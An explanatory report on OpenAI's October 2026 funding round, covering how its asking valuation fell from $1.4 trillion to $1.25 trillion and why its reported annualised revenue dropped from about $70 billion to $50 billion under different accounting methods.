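# OpenAI's funding round at a $1.25 trillion valuation, October 2026

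## OpenAI's earlier fundraising and how a private round is priced

In October 2026 OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money. CNBC broke the story on 22 October. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, drew on CNBC, Bloomberg and the Financial Times to report that investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the deal with Coatue, an American venture capital firm, and that OpenAI had first asked for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. OpenAI had closed on only $11 billion by 6 November, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, cited a Financial Times report that by the start of December OpenAI had cut its target to $20 billion and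 was struggling to reach even that.

OpenAI sells access to AI models. Consumers pay for ChatGPT subscriptions, companies pay for versions for their staff, and software developers pay to build the models into their own products. OpenAI also offers Codex, an agent that writes code, and has a young advertising business. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, including a little over 50 million subscribers. It also reported revenue of $2 billion a month, with more than 40 percent coming from business customers.

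This is a lot of money for a company whose main product was then less than four years old, but it covers only a small part of what OpenAI plans to buy. In February 2026 the company told investors that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion by 2030 on compute, meaning the chips and data centre capacity that train and run AI models. That is 25 years of revenue at the March rate of sales. OpenAI argues that more compute makes better models, which make better products, which bring in the revenue to pay for more compute. That may be right, but OpenAI has to pay for much of the capacity before the capacity earns anything, so it keeps going back to investors for cash.

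### The earlier prices

Every funding round has two valuations, which headlines often confuse. The pre-money valuation is the value that the company and its investors put on the business before the new money goes in. The post-money valuation is that figure plus the money raised. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a pre-money valuation of $730 billion for the company's last big round. Investors had committed $122 billion by the end of March, making the post-money valuation $852 billion.

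| Date | Deal | Money | Pre-money | Post-money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Funding round | $6.6 billion | about $150 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | Funding round | $40 billion | $260 billion | $300 billion |
| October 2025 | Employee share sale | $6.6 billion, to the sellers | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| March 2026 | Funding round | $122 billion | $730 billion | $852 billion |

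Unlike the other deals, the October 2025 deal raised no money for OpenAI, so the valuation before and after is the same. Current and former employees sold their own shares to investors including SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*, notes that the valuation in such a sale is separate from the one a company gets in a funding round. OpenAI had allowed sales of more than $10 billion, but employees sold only $6.6 billion. A person familiar with the deal suggested that staff kept shares because they were confident in the company. That's possible, but the shortfall could also be due to buyers holding back.

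Comparing post-money valuations makes OpenAI's price look as if it rose faster than it did. In *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025), OpenAI announced $40 billion in funding at a post-money valuation of $300 billion. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, called this almost double the $157 billion valuation of the previous October. But the $300 billion included the $40 billion that investors were putting in. It is fairer to compare the old post-money valuation with the new pre-money one, which SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* gives as $260 billion, a rise of 66 percent. The same calculation for 2026, from $852 billion in March to $1.25 trillion in October, gives a rise of 47 percent.

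The March 2026 round was by far OpenAI's largest up to then. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and SoftBank and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips OpenAI uses, agreed to invest $30 billion each. The remaining $12 billion came from Microsoft, many investment funds and, for the first time, individuals, who bought more than $3 billion of shares through their banks.

### From asking price to money in the bank

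A private company has to find buyers and agree on a share price with them, because its shares don't trade on an exchange. The company usually proposes a price first. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed one that valued the company at $1.4 trillion.

Such numbers tend to start from revenue. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) worked out that OpenAI's investors were paying about 13 times the $11.6 billion of revenue that the company reportedly expected in the following year. For a business growing this fast, last year's sales are out of date by the time anyone has added them up, so companies and investors often use annualised revenue instead. They take a short recent period, commonly one month, and scale it up to a year. OpenAI's $2 billion a month in March 2026 comes to $24 billion annualised, which makes the $852 billion valuation about 35 times annualised revenue. (The two multiples aren't strictly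 comparable, since the earlier one used a forecast.)

Annualised revenue is a projection of revenue that the company has not yet earned. It makes new products in particular look larger than their sales to date. In March 2026, after less than six weeks, OpenAI put its advertising pilot at more than $100 million of annual recurring revenue, a similar measure, or roughly $8 million a month. The projection also magnifies small errors. At 35 times annualised revenue, a monthly figure that is $100 million too high adds about $42 billion to the valuation.

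The lead investor does most of the negotiating and usually commits one of the largest sums, and the investors who follow rely to some degree on its judgement. SoftBank led the March 2025 round, committing $30 billion of the $40 billion, and negotiated a condition that the $300 billion valuation does not reflect. OpenAI was then trying to free its for-profit arm from the control of the nonprofit that governed it. Ghaffary reported that SoftBank could cut its contribution to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish this by the end of the year.

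Once the terms exist, other investors commit on the same basis. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported that in March 2026 five more firms, among them MGX and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed up to lead a further portion of about $10 billion. They joined nearly a month after OpenAI had announced its $730 billion price, and the final figures add up only if they accepted it. A round can therefore include many well-known investors even though only a handful of people negotiated its price.

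Investors then sign the documents. Until they do, they can ask for changes or walk away, so the late October reports described a deal that had not yet been signed. OpenAI told investors on 22 October that it wanted signatures by the end of the following week. The people who described the terms to Bloomberg warned that details could still change.

Investors who have signed pay at a close, and a large round often has several. One group pays at the first close, and the round stays open for more investors or later instalments. In the 2025 round, SoftBank paid $7.5 billion in April and the other $22.5 billion on 26 December, almost nine months after committing the money, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. For 2026, SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* set out three instalments of $10 billion, due on the first day of April,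 July and October. SoftBank borrowed $10 billion to pay the July instalment, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*.

Investors can promise much more money in a funding round than they have paid when it closes. When OpenAI declared its March 2026 round closed, it accurately described the $122 billion total as "committed capital". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that SoftBank still owed $20 billion after its first instalment, and that $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on conditions OpenAI had yet to meet. OpenAI therefore did not yet have $55 billion, or 45 percent, of the total.

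### What a private valuation measures

Investors in a private round agree on a price for the shares they are buying. The valuation comes from applying that price to every share in the company, including those nobody is selling. If the October 2026 round had raised the full $30 billion, the new investors would have owned 2.3 percent of a company valued at $1.28 trillion, including the new money, and the value of the other 97.7 percent would have been extrapolated from the price they paid.

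On a stock market, people who think a company is overvalued can sell their shares or bet against it, which pushes the price down. In a private round, sceptics mostly decline to invest. This can influence the price only if the company can't fill the round without them, as happened in October 2026, when some investors balked at a $1.4 trillion valuation.

The investors who do take part may also have reasons to invest that have little to do with the shares' value. Amazon and Nvidia supplied almost two thirds of the March 2026 commitments. OpenAI rents computing capacity from Amazon and runs on Nvidia's chips, so some of what the two companies invest may come back to them as sales. SoftBank already owned about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025. That holding gained about $25 billion on paper when the valuation rose from $500 billion in the employee sale to $730 billion almost five months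 later, in a round that SoftBank helped to lead. SoftBank therefore stood to gain from a high price while helping to agree it, though the price wasn't a sham, since SoftBank also committed $30 billion of its own at that valuation.

Investors in private rounds often receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company at a low price. This protection makes preferred shares worth more than ordinary ones, so a valuation that applies the preferred price to every share is too high.

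The price agreed in a private deal can also stay fixed even when a later deal values the company differently. In October 2025, SoftBank was among the buyers of OpenAI employees' shares at a $500 billion valuation. In December it invested another $22.5 billion in OpenAI at the $260 billion pre-money valuation it had agreed in March. The October valuation was nearly twice the one SoftBank paid two months later, and either could have been defended as OpenAI's value that December.

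Still, a private valuation has a real basis, because investors put billions of dollars behind it, often after seeing accounts that the public can't. But it doesn't show how much a large holder would get by selling. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the new price took the stake of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of the company, above $180 billion. No one had offered the foundation that much for its stake, and the amount is more than all the new money OpenAI raised in its largest round.

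In an initial public offering, or IPO, a company sells shares on a stock market for the first time, so a much wider group of buyers helps set the price than in a private round. Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, raised $81 billion in its IPO in late 2026. A company preparing for an IPO can start with a confidential filing, giving the regulator draft listing documents before the public can see them. OpenAI filed confidentially with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026.

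A bridge round funds a company until a later event such as an IPO, and OpenAI pitched the October deal to investors as an "opportunistic" bridge to its own. According to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round to tide it over*, it was generally assumed in March that the $122 billion would last until the listing. Investors in a bridge to an IPO expect the shares to trade publicly soon, so the price they will pay depends heavily on how they think the stock market will value the company. Those expectations were falling in the autumn of 2026. When Reuters reported OpenAI's first close in November, some investors were valuing Anthropic's coming IPO at about $1.5 trillion, down from earlier expectations closer to $2 trillion.

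## How the asking price fell from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion

The investors who started the talks reportedly offered to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion. OpenAI asked for $1.4 trillion but had come down to $1.25 trillion by 22 October, giving up $150 billion of the $200 billion gap. OpenAI declined to comment, so nearly everything known about the talks comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

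### The offer and the request

The Financial Times broke the story on 15 September. According to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI had held early talks with large investors about a round at about $1.2 trillion, and the investors had approached OpenAI first. Bloomberg reported on the same talks that day, citing a person who said the money could let OpenAI delay its stock market listing by a quarter or two. *OpenAI’s Next Round*, a newsletter from The Information that week, gave the figure as "$1.2 trillion or more", so $1.2 trillion may have been the bottom of a range.

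A day later The New York Times reported that OpenAI believed it should get a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion, a quarter more than the investors had proposed. The company pointed to growing demand for Codex and to its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The newspaper's sources stressed that OpenAI had made no decision and that its plans might change.

The New York Times also calculated that $1.5 trillion would be roughly double OpenAI's last valuation, which it gave as $730 billion. That was the pre-money valuation from the March round, so the newspaper's $1.5 trillion figure probably excluded new money too. The fairer comparison is with March's post-money valuation of $852 billion, which $1.5 trillion would have exceeded by 76 percent.

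The first report of a specific request came on 29 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, not including the money raised. Bloomberg's sources said these talks, too, were early and could change.

One reason given for the higher price was that OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown by 70 percent since July. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* that the revenue figure circulating by 1 October was close to $70 billion. That figure later fell to $50 billion, but investors had first heard of the $1.4 trillion request alongside the larger one.

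It isn't clear whether OpenAI came down from $1.5 trillion by $100 billion in the two weeks after The New York Times described its thinking, or never proposed $1.5 trillion to anyone. A company's view of the valuation it deserves, relayed by people familiar with the matter, is much less definite than a price in an investor pitch.

### Three weeks at $1.4 trillion

The press was still reporting the $1.4 trillion request on 21 October. That day, Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI wants to push its valuation above 1.4 trillion dollars*, drew on a Reuters report that OpenAI was stepping up its efforts to secure around $30 billion. The company wanted investors to commit before Anthropic's stock market debut, then expected in mid-November.

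CNBC reported the lower price the next day and said OpenAI wanted signatures by the end of the following week. Bloomberg put the cut at $150 billion. The Financial Times, citing documents it had seen, reported that some investors had pushed back on $1.4 trillion. The Reuters figure was probably already out of date among the negotiators when it was published, since investors need time to refuse one price and settle on another.

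The reported size of the round also changed, from a minimum of $30 billion to a maximum of $30 billion. In September, Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI was raising "at least" $30 billion. In October, CNBC's sources said it was raising "up to" $30 billion and that the final size was still open.

The following week ended on Friday 30 October, about two weeks before Anthropic's expected listing. That timing probably helped the buyers. OpenAI could have held out for $1.4 trillion, but waiting would have brought it closer to the listing, when investors could buy shares in another large AI company at a price set on the stock market. Investors who suspected that Anthropic's shares would start low had a reason to wait.

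Young (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* that AI shares were also selling off when the cut became public. Investors often judge a private company's price by those of listed companies in the same business, so a fall in AI shares can make a price proposed in September look expensive in October. Nobody has said how much of the $150 billion cut came from the sell-off, how much from the revenue figure and how much from investors thinking that $1.4 trillion was too high from the start.

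Reports differ slightly on when OpenAI asked for $1.4 trillion. Bloomberg dates the request to September, while Dina's account, based on the Financial Times, dates it to "earlier this month", meaning October. The number existed in September, because Bloomberg published it on the 29th. But Bloomberg's sources called those discussions early, and the Financial Times was working from documents. OpenAI most likely floated $1.4 trillion in conversation in late September and put it in writing for a wider group of investors in October. If so, both dates are correct, and the written price lasted three weeks at most.

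### Where the $1.5 trillion figure comes from

When OpenAI closed on its first $11 billion in November, news sites disagreed about how far the asking price had fallen. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, puts the original price at $1.4 trillion. Talk Fuse's *OpenAI secures $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) puts it at $1.5 trillion, which would make the cut $250 billion, or 17 percent.

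One possible explanation is a mix-up of currencies. The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, converted Bloomberg's US$30 billion into S$38.4 billion, a rate of 1.28 Singapore dollars to the US dollar. At that rate, the US$1.2 trillion that investors offered in September is S$1.54 trillion, and the newspaper's link to its earlier story about those talks contains the words "over 1.5 trillion". Someone who saw that number without the currency could easily have read it as US dollars and mistaken the investors' offer for OpenAI's higher asking price.

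A currency conversion may have happened somewhere, but it can't fully explain the difference. A single New York Times article gave both the $1.5 trillion figure and the $1.2 trillion offer in US dollars, and they came from two different sides, so one can't be a conversion of the other. *OpenAI надувают до $1,5 трлн* (2026), a summary of the article by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, gives the same two figures in US dollars.

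OpenAI reportedly believed it was worth $1.5 trillion in mid-September, before a funding round had taken shape, so "initial target" is a loose description of that figure. The first price that Bloomberg reported OpenAI seeking was $1.4 trillion. Both Bloomberg and the Financial Times measured the October cut from that price, making it a cut of $150 billion. Talk Fuse's $1.5 trillion figure is harder to defend because it credits its story to Bloomberg.

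### Eager investors or reluctant ones

People describing the deal to reporters gave two rather different impressions of demand. One was that investors had sought out OpenAI. The Financial Times and The New York Times both reported in September that investors had approached the company, and one of Bloomberg's sources said investors were leading the demand for the round. CNBC's sources called the deal "opportunistic", which means raising money because it is available, not because the company is short of it.

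In the other account, which the Financial Times reported in October, investors rejected the $1.4 trillion price. The cut is consistent with this, since a company with plenty of willing buyers doesn't normally lower its price by a tenth.

The two accounts can both be true, because investors may want shares at a $1.2 trillion valuation but not at $1.4 trillion. The investors who approached OpenAI in September proposed the lower figure. Bloomberg and the Financial Times both described $1.4 trillion as OpenAI's request, not as anyone's offer. OpenAI seems to have taken real interest at $1.2 trillion as a sign that it could charge much more, and then to have found that investors wouldn't pay the higher price.

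It is unclear whether the investors who made the September offer also led the October deal. Wheatley says the Emirati investors made the first approach, but *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), a close summary of the same CNBC report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, mentions only "investors" at that point. If Wheatley is right, and the Emiratis also made the $1.2 trillion offer, then the leaders of the round raised their offer by about 4 percent and got OpenAI to close the rest of the gap. If not, the September approach may have come from funds that later dropped out or took a smaller part.

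Where the two accounts conflict, the one about reluctant investors has better support. OpenAI's side pitched the round as "opportunistic", but no company tells investors that it is desperate. That description also fits poorly with Bloomberg's September story, which said the round was meant to give OpenAI capital "in place of an IPO", because a company that needs to replace money it had planned to raise elsewhere isn't just taking advantage of a friendly market. The Financial Times had documents, although these are better evidence of the price change than of the reasons for it. Even at $1.25 trillion, OpenAI had closed on only $11 billion by 6 November, which is hard to explain if investors were eager to buy.

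### What the lower price costs

Cutting the asking price from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, a drop of 10.7 percent, means OpenAI has to issue more shares to raise the same $30 billion, if it can raise that much. The $150 billion reduction doesn't take cash from OpenAI or anyone else.

If OpenAI had one billion shares, each would cost $1,400 at a pre-money valuation of $1.4 trillion, and $30 billion would buy 21.4 million new ones. At $1.25 trillion, each would cost $1,250, and the same money would buy 24 million, or 12 percent more. This percentage is the same for any number of existing shares. It is larger than the 10.7 percent price cut because the old price is 12 percent above the new one.

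To find the stake that the new investors end up with, divide their money by the post-money valuation:

- at $1.4 trillion, $30 billion ÷ $1,430 billion = 2.10 percent
- at $1.25 trillion, $30 billion ÷ $1,280 billion = 2.34 percent

At the lower price, the existing owners therefore give up about another quarter of one percent of the company, worth roughly $3 billion at the October valuation. That is about a fiftieth of the $150 billion headline drop. The loss is small because OpenAI was selling only a small part of the company. If it had been selling a fifth, the same 10.7 percent price cut would have cost the owners far more.

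The new investors see the price differently because it determines how highly the stock market must value OpenAI for them to make money. Ignoring any shares OpenAI issues before the listing, an investor who paid the October price makes money if the market values the company at more than $1.28 trillion. At the original price, the threshold would have been $1.43 trillion. With expectations for Anthropic's listing falling, investors had reason to negotiate for a threshold $150 billion lower.

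For employees and earlier investors, the cut mostly affects paper wealth. A 1 percent stake in OpenAI before the round would have been valued at $14 billion at the first price and is valued at $12.5 billion at the second. Its holder never had the $1.5 billion difference in a form they could spend, and the stake is still worth much more than it was in the spring.

The table below repeats these calculations for each price discussed in the talks, assuming that all four are pre-money valuations and that OpenAI raises the full $30 billion. The last column compares each price with the $852 billion post-money valuation that OpenAI announced in March.

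| Price | Where it came from | Stake bought with $30 billion | Rise since March |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | Investors' offer, mid-September | 2.44 percent | 41 percent |
| $1.25 trillion | OpenAI's reduced request, 22 October | 2.34 percent | 47 percent |
| $1.4 trillion | OpenAI's request, late September | 2.10 percent | 64 percent |
| $1.5 trillion | OpenAI's own view, mid-September | 1.96 percent | 76 percent |

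Every figure in the last column is a gain. The price of an OpenAI share was set to rise by almost half in under seven months, though the company had hoped for nearly two thirds. No one had ever bought shares at $1.4 trillion, so OpenAI had not lost a tenth of its value, as headlines about a $150 billion valuation cut suggest. Nor was this a down round, in which a company sells shares for less than in its previous round. Investors usually take a down round as a sign of trouble.

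## Why the annualised revenue figure fell from $70 billion to $50 billion

On 29 September 2026, the day OpenAI's $1.4 trillion request became public, Axios reported that the company's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion. Nine days later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors a figure close to $50 billion. Both figures are based on the same month's sales, but the larger one also includes money that customers paid to OpenAI's partners and that the partners kept.

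### Two figures for one month

The Axios story (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*) cited people familiar with OpenAI's finances, who said that revenue from businesses had more than doubled since the start of July, while total revenue had grown 70 percent. They also said OpenAI had added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025. The story didn't mention partners, or any difference between OpenAI's accounting and Anthropic's. Anthropic's latest figure was then about $65 billion, for July, so anyone comparing the two companies' figures would have thought OpenAI had roughly caught up.

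The lower figure came from a presentation to prospective investors, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). CNBC then confirmed it, according to *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差* (鲍), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The same investor documents put annualised revenue at about $30 billion at the end of July, compared with about $40 billion in earlier reports. Because the July figure was also lower, growth still looked about as fast as before. OpenAI told investors that annualised revenue had risen by 77 percent during the third quarter, and by 107 percent in its business with companies.

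A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the gap between the two figures came mainly from an attempt to produce a number that investors could compare directly with Anthropic's (*OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, published by KSL). Axios's sources gave the same explanation. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) reports that investors wanted a like-for-like figure, and that the $70 billion was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

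Reports disagree about who calculated the $70 billion figure. 鲍 attributes the conversion to OpenAI's investors, but Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event. Reuters had its own source, while 鲍 was relaying other outlets' reporting, so OpenAI probably supplied the number because investors had asked for it. This is reasonable if everyone who hears the number also hears how it differs from the company's usual one, but that explanation was missing by the time the number reached the press.

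Wheatley gives the earlier figure as $68 billion, which fits "almost $70 billion", but wrongly dates it to August. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $40 billion at the end of July, even by the method that gives the higher figure, so it would have had to grow by $28 billion in under three weeks.

### How one sale produces two revenue figures

Suppose a company pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, meaning a firm such as Amazon that rents out computing power over the internet and also sells other firms' software. The provider keeps part of the $100 and passes on the rest. Take a cut of $16, which is about what Anthropic's partners charge. The AI company can then record the sale in one of two ways:

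| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Partner's cut, recorded as a cost | $16 | nothing |
| Left over | $84 | $84 |

The AI company ends up with the same $84 under either method, so the choice doesn't affect profit or cash. It does change the revenue figure that investors use to set their price. Anthropic uses the gross method for its cloud sales, while OpenAI uses the net method for at least some of its partner sales.

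Under US accounting rules, a company records the whole price of a service only if it controls the service before the customer receives it. The rules call that company the principal. If the cloud provider is the principal, the AI company is in effect its supplier and records only what the provider pays it. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor whom Mills consulted, said that which company is the principal depends partly on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product.

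Anthropic argues that it is the principal because it sets the prices and delivers the service. On this view, the cloud providers are distribution channels, and their cut is listed among Anthropic's sales and marketing costs, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. But Amazon and Google supply much of the computing power behind Anthropic's models and often collect the customer's money. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and the two cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60 percent of it, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which relays Reuters' reporting on Anthropic's listing prospectus. A sceptic could say that these buyers can fairly be counted as the cloud companies' customers, since the cloud companies run the computers and send the bills. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both comply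 with the accounting rules, and two companies with different contracts can apply the same test and correctly get different answers.

Reports differ on what OpenAI leaves out. The Reuters story on KSL says that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, doesn't include revenue from sales through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google. Mills says in Axios that OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The Axios version is more plausible, because a company has to record the payments it receives for its product, and Reuters was probably abbreviating. Since Mills refers only to "certain" sales, OpenAI may record other partner sales in full. Those sales would be in both the $50 billion and the $70 billion, so they wouldn't contribute to the gap.

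### How much OpenAI sells through partners

The two totals contain some information about OpenAI's partner sales. Call its direct sales D, the amount that customers spend through partners P, and the share of P that OpenAI receives s. Then:

- net revenue = D + sP
- gross revenue = D + P
- the gap between them = (1 − s)P

The gap is the money the partners keep, about $20 billion a year at September's rate. If OpenAI's share of sales through partners were 20 percent, the partners would keep 80 percent, so those sales would total $20 billion ÷ 0.8 = $25 billion. Direct sales would then be $45 billion. Adding OpenAI's 20 percent share of partner sales, $5 billion, gives net revenue of $50 billion, and adding the full $25 billion gives gross revenue of $70 billion.

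The 20 percent is only an example. Neither Axios nor Reuters reported OpenAI's actual share, and the answer changes a lot with it:

| OpenAI's share of partner sales | Sales through partners | Direct sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| 20 percent | $25 billion | $45 billion |
| 40 percent | $33 billion | $37 billion |
| 60 percent | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| 84 percent | $125 billion | impossible |

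The last row uses the share Anthropic keeps of sales made through cloud providers. OpenAI can't have the same terms, because its partners would then have to sell $125 billion of its services a year, more than its total sales of $70 billion, which include direct sales. OpenAI's share could be at most 71 percent, and only if it sold everything through partners.

The real limit is probably lower, since many people pay OpenAI directly for ChatGPT. In March, business customers brought in a little over 40 percent of revenue, and business sales have grown faster than the rest since. If consumers now account for half of the $50 billion and pay all of it directly, partner sales could be at most $45 billion, and OpenAI's share of them at most 56 percent. Both totals are rounded, so these limits could be off by a few points. They also depend on partner accounting explaining the whole gap, but Reuters'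 source said only that it was the main reason.

### Why the method matters more for OpenAI than for Anthropic

Anthropic would lose much less revenue by switching methods. Amazon and Google handled $2.16 billion of its sales in 2025, or 47 percent of the total, and Reuters calculated that they kept about $351 million, according to 龙. Taking that out would have cut Anthropic's revenue by about 8 percent. Going from gross to net cuts OpenAI's annualised revenue by 29 percent, from $70 billion to $50 billion. (Going the other way adds 40 percent, because the starting number is smaller.)

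The size of the cut depends on the share of sales a company makes through partners and the share of that money the partners keep. Anthropic makes 47 percent of its sales through partners, who keep 16 percent of the money, so its cut is about 8 percent. OpenAI's cut is 29 percent. If half of its gross sales went through partners, they would have to keep 57 percent of the money from those sales, and if less than half did, they would have to keep even more.

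A partner that keeps 16 percent is charging something like a sales commission, while one that keeps more than half looks more like a company that sells its own product and pays OpenAI for an important component. This is an inference from the totals, since neither Axios nor Reuters explains the difference. If it is correct, OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to account for partner sales differently. In that case, the $70 billion figure, though intended as a fair comparison, was a poor one because it applied Anthropic's method to contracts unlike Anthropic's.

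Customers were spending at a rate of nearly $70 billion a year on products that use OpenAI's models, so the gross figure is arguably the better measure of how popular those models are. The $50 billion figure is more useful for judging how OpenAI will pay its bills, because it leaves out the partners' share, which OpenAI can't spend.

OpenAI had objected to the gross method three months earlier. In June, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors and employees that the method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it was following established accounting standards. OpenAI's claim holds up reasonably well for 2026 but not for 2025, when the difference was about a third of a billion dollars. On annualised revenue of $65 billion, as in July 2026, 8 percent would be $5.2 billion.

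Quarterly revenue allows a better comparison, because it measures sales that have already happened. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, the latter from a Bloomberg report relayed by Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI sees quarterly revenue rise by nearly 50% to $10bn*. The table takes 8 percent off Anthropic's revenue to put it on a net basis:

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic, as reported | Anthropic, minus 8 percent |
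|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.5 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Third | $10 billion | about $17 billion | about $15.6 billion |

The 8 percent figure comes from 2025 and may be too low for 2026, because the share of Anthropic's sales made through cloud companies had been rising, from 11 percent in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025. But even if all its third-quarter sales had gone through them at the same commission, Anthropic's net revenue would have been about $14.3 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI's.

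Anthropic's lead is smaller if both companies use the gross method, which OpenAI criticised in June. Adding 40 percent to OpenAI's third-quarter revenue gives about $14 billion, or 82 percent of Anthropic's revenue, compared with 64 percent on a net basis.

### What annualised revenue hides

Even $50 billion is much more than OpenAI had earned in any year. An annualised $50 billion means about $4.2 billion in September, which is more than 60 percent of the $6.7 billion the company took in during the whole second quarter.

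The table shows OpenAI's actual revenue in 2026 alongside the annualised figures. The first-quarter figure is the least certain. Augment, a firm that trades private companies' shares, published it in *Anthropic's S-1* and credited it to The Information. It fits the $2 billion a month that OpenAI announced in March, though.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue in the quarter | Quarter times four | Annualised revenue |
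|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | | | $20 billion |
| First quarter | about $5.7 billion | $23 billion | $24 billion in March |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $27 billion | about $28 billion at the end of June |
| Third quarter | $10 billion | $40 billion | almost $50 billion in September |
| October and November | | | about $50 billion at the end of November |

(The June figure follows from the 77 percent growth that OpenAI reported for the third quarter.)

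OpenAI's revenue over the first nine months of the year was about $22.4 billion. If revenue continues at September's rate, the fourth quarter will add $12.5 billion, bringing the year's total to about $35 billion. That is $15 billion less than the annualised figure of $50 billion, and half the $70 billion figure that circulated in September.

The quarterly revenue of $10 billion can be used as a rough check on the two methods. On the net method, the annualised figures of $30 billion at the end of July and $50 billion in September work out at $2.5 billion and about $4.2 billion a month. August revenue would then have to be about $3.3 billion for the quarter to reach $10 billion, which is consistent with steady growth. On the gross method, the figures of $40 billion and $70 billion work out at $3.3 billion and $5.8 billion a month, which leaves less than $1 billion for August. The $10 billion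 is therefore almost certainly net revenue, which supports the $50 billion figure.

鲍 describes the 77 percent as growth from the same period a year earlier, while Wheatley describes it as growth in annualised revenue during the quarter. Wheatley must be right, because Bloomberg reported that third-quarter revenue was nearly three times that of a year earlier, an increase of almost 200 percent.

One problem with annualised revenue is that it has no standard definition. It can be based on a period as short as one day, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, and OpenAI declined to say how it calculates the figure. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) partly explains the method, reporting that OpenAI takes the revenue from current subscriptions and adds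 an estimate for a full year of usage, which it extrapolates from customers' latest activity.

Usage revenue is less reliable than subscription revenue. A subscriber who pays $20 a month adds $240 to the annualised figure, and will probably pay most of it. A software company that spends $1,000 on OpenAI's models during one busy month adds $12,000, even if the project is finished and it spends nothing the next month. OpenAI's growth in the third quarter came largely from businesses using its models more, so much of the increase presumably came from usage spending like this. Axios's September headline called the figure "annual recurring revenue", which makes it sound safer than it is, because investors normally use that term for subscriptions they expect customers to renew.

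Growth then stopped, and at the end of November annualised revenue was still about $50 billion, about 20 percent below what OpenAI had expected internally, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Forlini. A Korean summary of the same report adds that neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as the company had hoped (박, 2026). The Journal's sources blamed a poor reception for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI pointed to advertising in ChatGPT, which had reached $3 billion in annualised revenue. This was up from about $100 million for the pilot in March, but still only 6 percent of the total.

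A 20 percent shortfall implies that OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion. That forecast was presumably a net figure, as the $50 billion is, so OpenAI did not expect net revenue to reach $70 billion by the end of November. Reaching it would have required 40 percent growth from September's level, and two months later net revenue had barely grown.

### The fall in AI shares on 8 October

When bad news about OpenAI comes out, investors sell the shares of listed companies around it. After the Financial Times story on 8 October, this is how far some of them fell, according to Wheatley and, for Nebius and the two makers of optical parts, 鲍:

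| Company | Business | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Optoelectronics | Optical parts for data centres | 13 percent |
| Coherent | Optical parts for data centres | 9.6 percent |
| CoreWeave | Renting out AI chips | 8 percent |
| Nebius | Renting out AI chips | more than 7 percent |
| Oracle | Software and cloud computing | 5.5 percent |
| Intel | Chips | 5.3 percent |
| Super Micro Computer | Servers | almost 5 percent |
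| AMD | Chips | 4 percent |
| Broadcom | Chips | 4 percent |
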